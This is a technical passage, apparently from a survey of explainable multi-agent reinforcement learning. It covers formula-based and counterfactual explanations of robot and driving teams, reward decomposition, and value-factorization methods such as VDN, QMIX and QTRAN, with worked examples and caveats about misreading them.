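To answer "When does the aerial robot rescue the victim?", the program separates the abstract states in which the robot took that action at least once in the recorded runs from those in which it never did. It then looks for the shortest logical formula that is true of every state in the first group and false of every state in the second. Finally, it uses a sentence template to turn the formula into words.

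Here is a small case to work by hand, with one fact per robot:

| Aerial robot detects victim | Ground robot 1 detects victim | Ground robot 2 detects victim | Rescue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| No | Yes or no | Yes or no | No |

The Quine-McCluskey algorithm, a standard procedure for shortening logical formulas, merges any two of the three rows with a rescue that differ in a single fact. The first two rows differ only in whether ground robot 2 detects the victim, so they merge into "the aerial robot and ground robot 1 detect the victim." The first and third merge into "the aerial robot and ground robot 2 detect the victim." No further merges are possible, and the answer needs both conditions because each covers a row that the other doesn't. So the aerial robot rescues the victim when it and ground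 robot 1 detect the victim, or when it and ground robot 2 do.

For a "why not" question, one group contains only the situation the observer asks about, and the other contains the states in which the team did act. If only the aerial robot detects the victim, the shortest formula that separates this situation from the three rescue rows is "neither ground robot 1 nor ground robot 2 detects the victim." This contrastive answer leaves out the aerial robot's detection because it is also true in the rescue rows.

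The wording can still mislead. In a sample answer from Boggess and colleagues, two robots don't remove an obstacle because the first doesn't detect it and the second doesn't either. The answer about the victim has the same form, but the aerial robot needs only one ground robot for a rescue, while removing the obstacle takes both. An observer who sent one ground robot over would make the rescue possible but not the removal. The "when" answers show the difference, since one of them contains an "or."

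"What" questions need no formula. The program collects the actions that the robot took in matching states and reports the most frequent.

An answer to a "when" question doesn't show how often the action occurs. The first group includes any state where the team attempted the rescue, even if it did so only once in a thousand visits. The aerial robot may therefore usually do something else when the stated condition holds.

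### What the relevance filter adds

If the program uses every fact about every robot, it finds patterns that are true of the runs but useless. Its unfiltered answer to the question about the aerial robot was that the robot rescues the victim when it detects the victim and ground robot 1 either doesn't detect the fire or doesn't detect the obstacle. The condition on ground robot 1 rules out only the case in which it detects both at once. The answer leaves out that the aerial robot needs a partner.

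Boggess and colleagues therefore added a relevance filter that uses rules supplied by the user, such as "a rescue takes the aerial robot and one ground robot." With this rule, the program ignores facts about the fire and the obstacle, and it counts a state as a match only if the aerial robot and a ground robot attempted the rescue together.

For three robots with six facts each, this reduces the formula from 18 variables to 6. The worst-case work roughly triples with every added variable, so the filter saves a great deal of time. These are the runtimes for "when" questions:

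| Team | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue, 3 robots | 72.4 ms | 1.2 ms |
| Search and rescue, 4 robots | Over 1 hour | 31.4 ms |
| Search and rescue, 5 robots | Over 1 hour | 73.6 ms |
| Warehouse, 4 robots | 3.3 s | 82.7 ms |
| Warehouse, 19 robots | Over 1 hour | 3.9 s |

"Why not" questions show a similar pattern. "What" questions took less than 25 milliseconds either way.

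The user already had some of the information that the filter adds to the answers. The filtered program's statement that the aerial robot needs a ground robot's help largely repeats the user's own rule. The new information, which comes from the runs, is that the robots act on this rule when both detect the victim.

The filter can also hide faults. If the aerial robot often tries to rescue the victim alone and fails, the unfiltered program counts those states as matches, but the filtered program counts them as non-matches. If a user adds the rule that pushing the heavy object takes two robots, the filtered answer to "When does robot 1 push?" will cover only joint pushes. A supervisor looking for poor coordination would want to know about solo pushes too, and should compare the filtered and unfiltered answers when the team is small enough to allow it.

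Answers to "what" questions have a related weakness, because the filter discards irrelevant actions before the program counts. Without the filter, the program reported that the aerial robot can rescue the victim, move or wait when it detects the victim. With the filter, it reported that the robot is "most likely" to rescue the victim. If rescuing is the only relevant action, the program would give that same answer even if the robot waited nine times out of ten.

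### Asking for a different order of tasks

In 2023, Boggess and colleagues extended the approach to questions about a whole sequence of tasks. In their example, the usual plan is for robots II and III to fight the fire, then robots I and II to remove the obstacle, then robots I and III to rescue the victim. An observer asks why the plan isn't for robots I and II to remove the obstacle, then robot I to rescue the victim alone, then robots II and III to fight the fire.

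The program turns this request into a formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events:

P>0 [ ◇ (obstacle by I and II ∧ ◇ (victim by I ∧ ◇ fire by II and III)) ]

The diamond means "eventually," ∧ means "and," and P>0 means "with a probability above zero." The formula is true if there is some chance that robots I and II eventually remove the obstacle, robot I later rescues the victim, and robots II and III fight the fire after that. Other tasks can happen in between.

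The program then builds an abstract model whose states record which tasks each robot has completed. A model checker exhaustively searches the paths through this model for one that satisfies the formula. If it finds one, the program reports to the observer that the request is feasible.

If the program finds no path that fulfills the request, the recorded runs may have missed the behavior, so it collects more runs in a step called guided rollout. It scores each state by how many items of the request the team has fulfilled on the way there, and abandons paths that have broken the request. It starts with the highest-scoring state and breaks ties in favor of states with fewer samples. From a real situation recorded in that state, it restarts the simulated team and lets it act for up to 50 steps. It does this ten times in all, adds the new transitions to the model and checks the formula again.

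In the example, the request still fails, at its first item. The program compares the states in which robots I and II have just removed the obstacle with all other states. The Quine-McCluskey algorithm returns a formula in which robots II and III have fought the fire and robots I and II have removed the obstacle. A robot can complete only one task at a time, so the firefighting must have come earlier. The observer learns that the robots must fight the fire before they can remove the obstacle.

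The program makes the smallest possible repair to the request, moving the fire to the front, and checks it again. The first two items now succeed, but the third fails because robots I and III worked together in every sampled rescue. The program explains that robot I needs robot III's help, adds robot III to the request, and finds that the request is now feasible. The repaired request is identical to the robots' usual plan, so the observer has learned two reasons why the original request failed but hasn't found an alternative plan.

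For three rescue robots, checking a feasible request took 0.8 seconds and explaining an infeasible one took 2.2 seconds. For five robots, the times were 24 and 90 seconds. The largest team had nine agents, some of which had to stand on pressure plates to open doors for the rest. Its times were 1.4 and 127 seconds.

### What "infeasible" rests on

Boggess and colleagues define a request as feasible if the trained team could carry it out in at least one run. They call a request infeasible only "with high probability," and only if the extra runs are numerous and long enough. Ten runs are few enough to miss a feasible sequence. If a sequence follows from some situation 1 percent of the time, ten restarts from that situation will miss it about 90 percent of the time. Even if the sequence has a 25 percent chance, all ten restarts will miss it about once in 18 attempts.

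Taken literally, the definition rules out very little. Many trained networks give every action a nonzero probability, so a team of them could by chance do almost anything the environment allows. For such a team, "infeasible" can mean either that the environment forbids a sequence of actions or that the sequence is too rare to have shown up.

The explanations don't distinguish facts about the map from habits learned in training. "The robots must fight the fire first" could mean that the fire blocks the way to the obstacle, but a team that always happens to start with the fire would produce exactly the same formula. The difference matters to a supervisor because retraining could change only the habit. To check, one could place robots I and II beside the obstacle while the fire is still burning, override their policies and make them try to remove the obstacle.

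A "yes" can also be wrong, because a path through the model can combine parts of different runs that can't occur in the same run, as in the earlier example of 100 rescue missions. Boggess and colleagues argue that a path guarantees a possible run because every transition in it occurred in some recorded run, but those runs may be different ones. A model of completed tasks has this flaw too if the same robots can do two tasks in either order. A single recorded or simulated run that fits the whole request would confirm that it is possible.

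### When nobody knows the order

In their 2026 paper, Boggess and colleagues use Hasse diagrams to answer questions about decentralized teams, whose separate logs may not show what happened first.

One robot's log lists A and then C, and its teammate's log lists only B. If an observer asks when the first robot does C, the program finds C in the diagram and checks which tasks connect to it through arrows. A comes before C. B is not connected to C in either direction, so the program adds B to a list of uncertain facts. When it computes the formula, it assumes that B was complete before C to avoid missing a real requirement, but marks this condition as uncertain. The answer is that A *must* be complete before the robot does C, and B *may* need to be.

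For "what" questions, the program reports that the tasks directly after C in the diagrams come next, and that the unconnected tasks may come next.

Boggess and colleagues compared their "when" answers with those from a single-agent method, which they applied to each robot separately before merging the results:

| Team | "Must" conditions | "May" conditions | Conditions from the single-agent method |
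|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue (9 agents, 7 tasks) | 9 | 2 | 54 |
| Foraging (9 agents, 9 tasks) | 13 | 11 | 104 |
| Warehouse (4 agents, 19 tasks) | 0 | 153 | 267 |
| Pressure plates (7 agents, 6 tasks) | 8 | 3 | 20 |

The answers are much shorter than the merged ones, but the warehouse answer contains 153 conditions that may matter and none that must. This accurately reflects how little can be learned about order from the logs, but it is almost useless to a warehouse manager. In other answers, some of the "must" conditions add no information. In one of Boggess and colleagues' examples, agents 2 and 4 can complete task C only if agent 2 completes task C and agent 4 completes task C.

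The words "may" and "must" can both mislead. "B may need to be complete" means only that the order of B and C is unknown, but it sounds like a suspicion that C depends on B. The program would also answer "A must be complete" if a robot always did A before C without needing to, so that answer doesn't show that A is a requirement.

The "what" answers also combine different episodes. In the warehouse, the program listed nine tasks as certain to come right after the task in question. Four robots can move on to at most four next tasks, so the nine must come from several episodes. Counting how many episodes included each task would give the observer a better idea of what to expect.

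### Causes from simulated alternatives

All these answers describe what tended to happen together in the team's runs. Another approach is to return to the moment before a decision, replay events many times with variations, and see what changes the decision. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) does this for self-driving cars with a program called CEMA.

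When a passenger asks why the car changed lanes, CEMA rewinds the traffic to before the lane change. It then simulates 100 alternative futures, in which the other vehicles may have different destinations and take different routes. For each future, it records whether the car changed lanes, what the other vehicles did, and how the car fared on travel time, collisions, comfort and reaching its destination.

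From this data, CEMA computes two kinds of explanation, the first of which is about the car's goals. It averages each kind of reward separately over the futures with a lane change and those without one, then finds the largest difference. If the car arrives after 20 seconds on average when it changes lanes and 25 when it doesn't, and little else differs, the explanation is that changing lanes saves time.

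The second kind is about the other vehicles. CEMA fits a simple statistical model, logistic regression, that predicts from their behavior whether the car will change lanes. If the vehicle ahead slows down in 54 of 60 futures with a lane change but only 10 of 40 without one, slowing down gets a large weight, and CEMA reports it as a cause.

The two kinds can follow each other in a conversation. In one scenario, another vehicle cut in ahead of the car. CEMA first explained that changing lanes would shorten the trip, then that the other vehicle would be slower, and then that this was because it was going to brake and turn right. When asked what would have happened if the vehicle hadn't cut in, CEMA answered that the car would have gone straight on.

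CEMA's answers agreed with explanations from experts who had helped develop the car's planning software. They also held up when Gyevnar and colleagues increased the traffic in this scenario to 20 vehicles, which gave CEMA 180 features to choose from, most of them irrelevant. CEMA identified the same main causes with fewer simulations and with less accurate predictions of the other drivers.

CEMA needs only a simulator that assigns sensible probabilities to what might happen next, and a trained team's joint policy could serve as that simulator. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2022) instead uses a fixed diagram of what can cause what, in the form of a causal model of the computation that produces a policy. Gyevnar and colleagues argue that such models grow too large in busy traffic and need frequent rebuilding as the situation changes.

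But explaining a trained team would be harder than this test. The car used a planner with explicit goals, so its reasons were on record, unlike those of a learned policy. CEMA also explains one agent at a time and treats the others as its surroundings. If robots 1 and 2 split up because of a cue they share, CEMA might name each robot's movement as the cause of the other's.

Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, use a language model to choose experiments. Their program, AXIS, gives it four commands for a driving simulator: add a vehicle, remove one, make one act differently from a certain moment, or look up what one was doing. After up to ten rounds, the language model writes an explanation. In one case, the simulated car stayed in its lane both when another vehicle didn't merge and when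 that vehicle was removed. This is better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be, because only one thing changed in each simulation.

The researchers tested AXIS with five language models on ten scenarios, using another language model instead of people to judge the explanations. For all five models, the judge rated explanations written with the simulator as more correct than those written without it, by 0.23 to 0.64 points on a five-point scale. Given the explanations written with the simulator, the judge also correctly identified vehicles' goals more often for four of the five models. It correctly predicted the next action more often for only two models, and less often for the other three.

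Most of these differences are small compared with their margins of error. Gyevnár and colleagues also scored the best explanation from each series of rounds. They chose it partly by its correctness rating, which favors AXIS. The results are therefore only weak evidence that such explanations help anyone predict what agents will do.

### Regularities and reasons

Answers in the style of Boggess and colleagues describe the conditions under which a team acts, but critics object that this doesn't explain why it acts. In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) argue that such answers cover only the immediate situation and ignore the agent's goals, which people usually want explanations to refer to.

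The objection is correct, but it matters more for some questions than for others. An observer who knows that the aerial robot attempts a rescue only when a ground robot is with it can predict the next rescue without knowing either robot's goal. This works as long as the next mission resembles the recorded ones, but when something new happens, the observer needs to know the purpose of the behavior.

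To find out whether the second ground robot is pursuing the rescue or has only learned a route, one could block its usual route to the victim. An example that Miller repeats suggests this test. Romeo would climb or knock down a wall between him and Juliet, whereas iron filings drawn to a magnet would stop at one. If the robot finds another way, that is evidence that it is pursuing the rescue. If it keeps driving into the barrier, it has probably learned a route. A formula based on runs in which the route was always open would not show either outcome.

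*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines what it means to act for the sake of an outcome. An agent intended an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. For example, the second ground robot went to the victim for the sake of the rescue if going to the obstacle would have been just as good for it with the rescue guaranteed. If going to the victim would still have been better, the rescue alone doesn't explain the robot's choice. Applying the definition requires knowing what the agent believes about the consequences of its actions, which no one can read directly from a trained network.

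An agent's value estimates don't reveal which future states it expects. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) prove this in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* with an agent that can take an upper or a lower route, each worth 2 in the end. Its estimate for the starting point is 2 in both cases, so an observer can't tell from it which route the agent expects to take. Yau and colleagues conclude that a program has to record the expected future states during training, alongside the value estimates.

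Simulating the trained agent would show which route it takes, but that route may differ from the one its training led it to expect. Yau and colleagues note that such mismatches are particularly common with several agents, because the others can change their behavior. If a robot's partner used to push 30 percent of the time, the robot may act as if that were still true after the partner has improved.

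Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues propose a way to explain an agent's behavior without access to its network. People suggest goals the agent might have, such as delivering soup in a cooking game, and a program measures how well the observed behavior fits each one. The program also identifies situations that none of the suggested goals explain, so people can suggest more. People can therefore check their guesses about the agent's purpose, although a good fit doesn't rule out a different goal that would have led to the same behavior.

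The other part of the objection is that people have to supply the features and cooperation rules, so explanations can't include facts that nobody supplied. Gyevnar and colleagues reply that every system that produces explanations for ordinary users needs someone to choose meaningful features. Programs can generate features automatically, but Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues warn that the results, such as a "high sugar" category with an arbitrary threshold, may be unreadable.

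A missing feature at least gives a warning sign. If two states have identical descriptions but the aerial robot attempts a rescue in only one of them, no formula can separate them. The robot is either choosing at random or responding to something that isn't on the list of features. A program that reported these conflicts along with the formula would show the user where to look for the missing feature.

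## Reading the team's value estimates as an explanation

A single value estimate doesn't explain much about a team's choice, even though many trained teams choose the joint action with the highest estimate. If the rescue team's estimate is 4 for going to the victim first and 2 for clearing the obstacle first, an observer learns which plan the team rates higher but not why.

Researchers split the team's value estimate in two ways. Reward decomposition splits it by kind of reward, such as safety, speed and cost, to show what the team expects to gain or lose. Value factorization splits it by agent. Researchers developed it to help teams learn and act, and an agent's number often doesn't measure its contribution. The two methods are easy to confuse because either can produce a short list of numbers that add up to the team's estimate.

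### Splitting the estimate by kind of reward

Many reward functions are sums. OpenAI Five's reward, for example, had more than ten parts, for things such as kills, deaths and net worth. Ordinary training adds these up before the agent learns from them, so the Q-value doesn't show which kinds of reward it consists of. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, train a separate estimate for each kind of reward c:

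Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a).

To explain why an agent prefers action a to action b, they subtract the estimates one kind at a time:

Δ_c = Q_c(s, a) − Q_c(s, b).

They worked with single agents, but the formulas hold equally well if a and b are joint actions. Suppose the rescue team has these estimates:

| Kind of reward | Victim first | Obstacle first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | 20 | 16 | +4 |
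| Time | −3 | −6 | +3 |
| Collisions | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| Fire damage | −9 | −4 | −5 |
| Battery use | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| **Total** | **4** | **2** | **+2** |

With ten or more kinds of reward, the full list can overwhelm people. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps only the reasons needed to justify the choice. The program adds up the disadvantages of the preferred action, here 5 + 1 = 6, then finds the smallest set of advantages that outweighs them. Rescue alone (4) does not exceed 6, but rescue and time together (7) do, so the explanation leaves out collisions.

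The program also shows why it needs both advantages. Without time, the smaller one, the remaining advantage is only 4. The program looks for the smallest set of disadvantages that exceeds 4, and fire damage (5) is enough by itself. The observer learns that the team goes to the victim first because it expects a better rescue and a shorter mission, which together outweigh the extra fire damage.

This answer is contrastive and short, as people's explanations tend to be. It leaves out battery use, so an observer worried about the batteries needs the full table. One can examine a single robot's choice by comparing two joint actions that differ only in what that robot does. The answer then holds for that situation and those teammates' actions, and it assumes that the team acts as usual afterwards.

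### Why the components must describe the same behavior

A simple way to train the components is to have each one learn separately to maximize its own kind of reward. The sum of their estimates can then be a total that no behavior could achieve. Juozapaitis and colleagues show this with an agent in a small grid world with treasure and gold. When the agent was just below the treasure, one step up would have collected it and ended the game, but the agent kept walking into a wall.

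The components showed why the agent walked into the wall. The treasure component included the reward for collecting the treasure later, and the gold component included the reward for getting the gold first. Walking into the wall left both possibilities open, so it had a higher total than taking the treasure, although the agent never went on to collect either.

The remedy is to base every component on the same next action, the one with the highest total. After each step, the estimate Q_c(s, a) moves toward

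r_c + γ · Q_c(s′, a⁺),

where r_c is the reward of kind c just received and a⁺ is the action with the highest total estimate in the next state s′. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that each component then converges to its correct value under the best policy, provided that the estimates are stored in a table and training keeps trying every action in every state. The proof doesn't cover neural networks. In the grid world, however, the researchers could calculate the correct values, and the components that their network learned were almost exactly right.

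The faulty components were still a good explanation of why the agent walked into the wall, since it acted on those numbers, but they were a bad guide to what would happen next. An observer has to keep these two uses of a value estimate separate, because an agent can act on an estimate that is wrong.

Wrong estimates can be the most useful ones for people who build agents. In a simulated moon landing, Juozapaitis and colleagues found positive estimates for some penalty components, which cannot be correct. They traced this to the training algorithm, which had amplified small early errors. They also found that the penalty for crashing hardly influenced a lander that touched down safely. The lander responded mainly to extra rewards that designers had added to guide training, which were for low speed and for being near the landing pad. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement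 Learning Agents* extends this kind of diagnosis to actor-critic methods. Experts made these diagnoses, and separate user studies have tested reward decomposition on other people.

If a decentralized team's estimates come from a critic, a large fire-damage component may reflect a fire that none of the robots had detected. In that case, the fire can't be any robot's reason for acting.

### Splitting the estimate by agent

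*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) studies how to train teams that receive only a shared reward. When one controller learned for the whole team, one agent sometimes became "lazy." It learned to do nothing because its exploration mostly got in the way of a teammate that had already learned something useful. When the agents learned separately, each received rewards for things its teammates had done out of its sight.

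Their value decomposition networks (VDN) approximate the team's estimate by a sum with one part per agent:

Q_tot ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ),

where hᵢ is agent i's history, as before. Despite the name, this is value factorization, because it splits the estimate by agent. Training compares the sum with the team's reward and adjusts all the parts to reduce the error. No part has a reward of its own to predict.

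After training, each agent chooses the action for which its own part is highest. Three rescue robots with five actions each need to compare only 15 numbers in total, instead of the estimates for 125 joint actions. This works only if the agents' separate choices add up to the best choice for the team. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, state the condition as

argmax Q_tot(h, a) = (argmax Q₁(h₁, a₁), …, argmax Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)),

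where "argmax" means the action with the highest estimate.

A sum always meets this condition, because raising any part raises the total. The same is true of other functions that rise with each part. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe QMIX, which combines the parts with a small neural network. The network's weights can't be negative, so Q_tot never falls when an agent's part rises:

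∂Q_tot / ∂Qᵢ ≥ 0.

Another network sets these weights based on the full state of the environment, so the same part can matter a lot in one situation and very little in another. The agents no longer need either network after training.

### Is an agent's part its contribution?

It is tempting to read an agent's part as the amount that the agent contributes to the team. The two robots at the heavy object, which earn 1 only if both push, show what can go wrong. Suppose the training data contain all four combinations equally often. The sum that fits these rewards best, in the sense of having the smallest squared errors, is this:

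| | Robot 2 pushes | Robot 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 pushes** | 0.75 (true value 1) | 0.25 (true value 0) |
| **Robot 1 waits** | 0.25 (true value 0) | −0.25 (true value 0) |

One way to get these totals is to give each robot 0.375 for pushing and −0.125 for waiting. Both robots then correctly choose to push. Switching from waiting to pushing truly gains 1 if the partner pushes and 0 if it waits, but these values make the gain appear to be 0.5 in both cases. An observer who saw robot 1 pushing alone would conclude from its value of 0.375 that it was helping, although it was achieving nothing.

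The figure of 0.5 is the average of the two true gains. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, prove a general version of this result for data from agents that choose independently and try every action. In the best-fitting sum, an agent's part for an action consists of three things:

- the average result of that action over whatever the teammates did in the data
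- minus a baseline that is the same for all of the agent's actions
- plus an arbitrary amount, as long as these amounts cancel out across the team

Because of the first item, the part depends on how the teammates acted in the data, as does the estimate of a robot that learns by itself. If robot 2 pushed in 90 percent of the data instead of half, pushing would appear to be worth 0.9 to robot 1 instead of 0.5.

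The arbitrary amount makes comparisons between agents unreliable. Add 10 to both of robot 1's numbers and subtract 10 from both of robot 2's:

| | Push | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1** | 10.375 | 9.875 |
| **Robot 2** | −9.625 | −10.125 |

Every total is the same as before, and both robots still push. But an observer who read each part as a robot's contribution would now think that robot 1 does all the work and robot 2 does harm.

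The inventors of these methods didn't claim that the parts are value estimates in their own right. Sunehag and colleagues don't require them to be value estimates for any particular reward. Rashid and colleagues call them utilities, because a single part doesn't estimate an expected return. According to *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024), a part can be "any arbitrary value in the sum."

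Part of the team's value estimate can also go to the wrong agent because of what that agent sees. According to *Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* (2023), the credit VDN assigns to an agent depends on how well the agent's own state and action predict the team's return. A ground robot standing near a rescue may see it clearly, so its part could rise sharply just before the reward arrives, even though the other two robots are doing the rescuing.

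QMIX allows even more freedom. It can represent the pushing table exactly, for instance by giving each robot 1 for pushing and 0 for waiting and multiplying the two. It could also give robot 2 a part of 100 for pushing and divide the product by 100. The team's estimates are perfect in both cases, but robot 2's part for pushing is a hundred times larger in the second. With QMIX, even the gap between an agent's best and second-best action can't be interpreted without knowing how the mixing network transforms it.

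Sometimes the parts do match the agents' contributions. Sunehag and colleagues examined a game called Fetch, in which two agents carry objects to a drop-off point. The team gets 3 points for each pickup and 5 for each delivery. The agents were told only the team's score, but the researchers knew which agent had caused each reward. In a plot of one game, each agent's part mostly rose before that agent's pickups and deliveries.

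Fetch suits this reading because each reward comes from one agent acting alone. The two agents also shared a single neural network, which makes it harder for training to shift a constant from one agent's value estimate to the other's. The researchers judged the match by looking at the plot, so the match is fairly weak evidence even for Fetch. A stricter test would have counted how often the larger rise belonged to the agent about to score.

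### When the parts lead to the wrong choice

A poor fit can also change what the team does. Rashid and colleagues show this with a game in which agent 1 first chooses between two tables of rewards. In the safe table, every combination of actions earns 7. In the risky table, the team earns 8 if both agents choose B, 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does.

A sum can't reproduce the risky table. VDN estimated the table's best outcome at 6.51, so agent 1 chose the safe table and the team earned 7. QMIX correctly estimated that outcome at 8, and its team earned 8. Telling an observer that VDN's agent avoided the risky table because it expected only 6.51 would correctly explain the choice, but would leave the observer with the wrong idea of what the table offers.

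Son and colleagues constructed a harder case, which defeats QMIX as well:

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **Agent 1: B** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: C** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

The best joint action is for both agents to choose A. But if the partner chooses at random, A earns −5.33 on average, compared with −4 for B or C. Any part of the team's value estimate that averages over the partner's choices therefore makes A look like the worst action. After 20,000 steps of random exploration, VDN's agents chose C and B, and QMIX's agents chose B and C, so both teams earned 0 instead of 8.

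This result depends on the training data. By the same arithmetic, an agent trained with VDN would assign A the highest value if its partner chose A more than 37.5 percent of the time in those data. Two teams with the same rewards and training method could therefore rate A in opposite ways.

Son and colleagues' own method, QTRAN, learns an unrestricted value estimate for joint actions alongside a sum of the agents' individual estimates. The sum has to match the joint estimate only at the best joint action and may be too high everywhere else. In the example, both agents correctly choose A.

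QTRAN's parts are nevertheless very misleading as an explanation. Agent 2's part is 4.16 for A and 2.29 for B, so switching to B seems to lower the team's reward by 1.87. When agent 1 chooses A, the switch actually lowers it by 20, from 8 to −12. QTRAN's unrestricted joint estimate for (A, B) was −12.02, which is almost exactly right. An observer should therefore look at the joint estimate and ignore the parts, even though the agents act on the parts.

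QTRAN has also been less successful in larger tasks. Rashid and colleagues found that it performed poorly in StarCraft battles, and they attribute this to the approximations that make it practical to train.

### Designs that people are meant to read

Liu, Zhu and Chen (2023), in *NA²Q*, try to make the split by agent readable by adding a term for every pair of agents:

Q_tot = f₀(s) + Σ αᵢ fᵢ(Qᵢ) + Σ αᵢⱼ fᵢⱼ(Qᵢ, Qⱼ).

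Each f is a small neural network that turns one or two agents' parts into a contribution, and each α is a weight that depends on the situation. The pair terms are an improvement because a reward for pushing together can now appear as the pair's contribution. Liu and colleagues stopped at pairs because people find larger groups hard to visualize, although groups of three improved performance. A reward that requires three robots at once therefore doesn't fit the formula exactly.

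The method produces three displays:

- a curve for each agent, which relates its part to its contribution
- a heat map for each pair of agents
- a mask over each agent's observation, which highlights the areas that are supposed to matter

Liu and colleagues tested the method on two foraging tasks, in which some food takes several agents to collect, and on 12 StarCraft scenarios. It performed about as well as the best of nine other methods, or better, so the added structure didn't hurt the teams' performance.

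The evidence that the displays are readable comes mainly from moments the researchers picked and interpreted themselves. In one StarCraft battle, an agent that ran away from its teammates had a low contribution. At another moment, two agents that surrounded an enemy had a high contribution as a pair, while the third agent had a high individual contribution (1.089) for luring enemies into a chase. These interpretations are sensible, but people who know what the agents are doing can easily find a sensible interpretation for a number.

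One of the averages could mislead an observer. Over many battles, the agent that specialized in luring enemies mostly had a negative contribution. Liu and colleagues suggest that it died earlier than the others, and that dead agents have low values. A manager who replaced the agent with the lowest average might remove the one whose sacrifice wins the battles. One could test whether the sacrifice helps by replacing that agent with one that fights normally and comparing the win rates.

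The researchers checked whether the curves are stable and found a standard deviation of 0.124 across ten separately trained teams, so training tends to produce similar curves. Those curves could still all be misleading in the same way. Their upward slope isn't evidence against this, because the design forces each contribution to rise with the agent's part.

The pair terms also introduce an ambiguity. Suppose a cart moves 1 meter if one robot pushes it and 3 meters if both do. One could credit each robot with 1 meter and the pair with 1 extra meter, or credit the robots with nothing and the pair with all 3 meters. Both fit the data exactly and obey the formula, so the data alone can't determine how much the pair contributed.

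In the foraging task, Liu and colleagues cite weights of 0.02 and 0.03 for two agents and 0.10 for the pair as a sign of cooperation. But a contribution is the weight multiplied by the value, so a weight of 0.10 on a value of 1 contributes less than a weight of 0.03 on a value of 5.

A more basic problem with the masks is that an agent's action comes from its part Qᵢ, which doesn't take the mask as an input. Training rewards a mask for reproducing the observation from as few highlighted areas as possible, and the same encoding helps to set the weights α. A highlighted piece of food may well have attracted the agent, but to confirm this, one would have to remove the food and see whether the action changes. Chen and colleagues object more broadly that such displays highlight parts of the situation without showing how the policy uses them.

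*MIXRTs* (2022) replaces the agents' neural networks with soft decision trees that have a memory of earlier observations. Each test in a soft tree sends a case down both branches with different weights. An observer can follow the path from the first test to the action, see which features had the most influence, and look up each agent's contribution to the team. The path is part of the policy, so it doesn't have the fidelity problems of a tree that imitates a network. The contributions still come from splitting a team's value by agent, and they need the same checks as VDN's parts.

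Later work has combined these ideas. Saulières lists a 2023 method that explains both the overall policy and single actions by using reward decomposition with a policy divided into subtasks. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation* (2024) applies reward decomposition within a factorized team that adjusts how virtual- and augmented-reality systems compress their data. Splitting a team's estimate both ways can give a table with a row for each agent and a column for each kind of reward. The column totals are easier to defend than the individual entries, because moving a constant from one agent to another within a column changes the entries but not the total.

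### Which readings are legitimate

If an agent always takes the action for which its own part is highest, the ranking of actions by that part in a given situation correctly explains its choice. This is true for VDN, QMIX and QTRAN. This ranking explains why robot 1 pushed instead of waiting, but only in the sense that its part was higher for pushing.

In VDN, the difference between an agent's values for two actions is the gain from choosing one over the other, averaged over the teammates' actions in training. To interpret it, an observer needs to know how the teammates behaved then and whether they still behave that way. Before comparing agents, one should remove the arbitrary constants, for example by subtracting each agent's value for waiting from its other values. Both robots at the heavy object then get 0.5 for pushing, however the constants were split between them.

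Reading the parts as contributions also requires that the agents' effects really do add up. For two robots, researchers can test this by restarting a simulation from the same situation with each of the four combinations of actions and calculating

Q(both act) − Q(only robot 1 acts) − Q(only robot 2 acts) + Q(neither acts).

If the result is close to 0, each robot's action is worth about the same whatever the other does, and one number per robot describes their contributions fairly. For the heavy object, the result is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, as large as the whole reward. Robot 1 contributes 1 if robot 2 pushes and 0 if it waits, so an accurate display would show both numbers. Counterfactual credit methods make such comparisons explicitly by changing one agent's action while holding the others fixed.

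## Explaining agents by their roles and intentions

People watching a team tend to describe its members by their jobs and aims, calling one robot "the defender" or saying that two others are "trying to reach the victim." A role is a lasting pattern of behavior that an agent takes on within the team's division of labor. An intention is an outcome the agent's behavior is directed at, so the agent would act differently if reaching that outcome required it.

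A difference in behavior is not enough to show that agents have different roles or intentions. If ground robot 2 went to the victim today and ground robot 1 didn't, robot 2 may have started closer. To have the role of rescuer, robot 2 would have to do this job in mission after mission while its teammates did others. To intend the rescue, it would have to head for the victim from other places too, since goal-directed agents reach their goal from many starting points, as Samengo notes in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017).

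Roles and intentions also don't always match. The aerial robot and a ground robot may intend the same rescue but have different roles in it. A robot that always waits in the same doorway may serve as the team's guard without responding to intruders.

### Roles built into the agents

Some training methods give each agent an explicit role, mainly to help the team learn. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *ROMA*, represent a role as three numbers. At every step, a small network computes a probability distribution over roles from the agent's current observation, and the program draws the agent's role from it. Another network turns the role into some of the weights of the agent's own network, so agents with similar roles follow similar policies. The rest of the training works as in QMIX, with two extra terms:

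L = L_TD + λ_I · L_I + λ_D · L_D.

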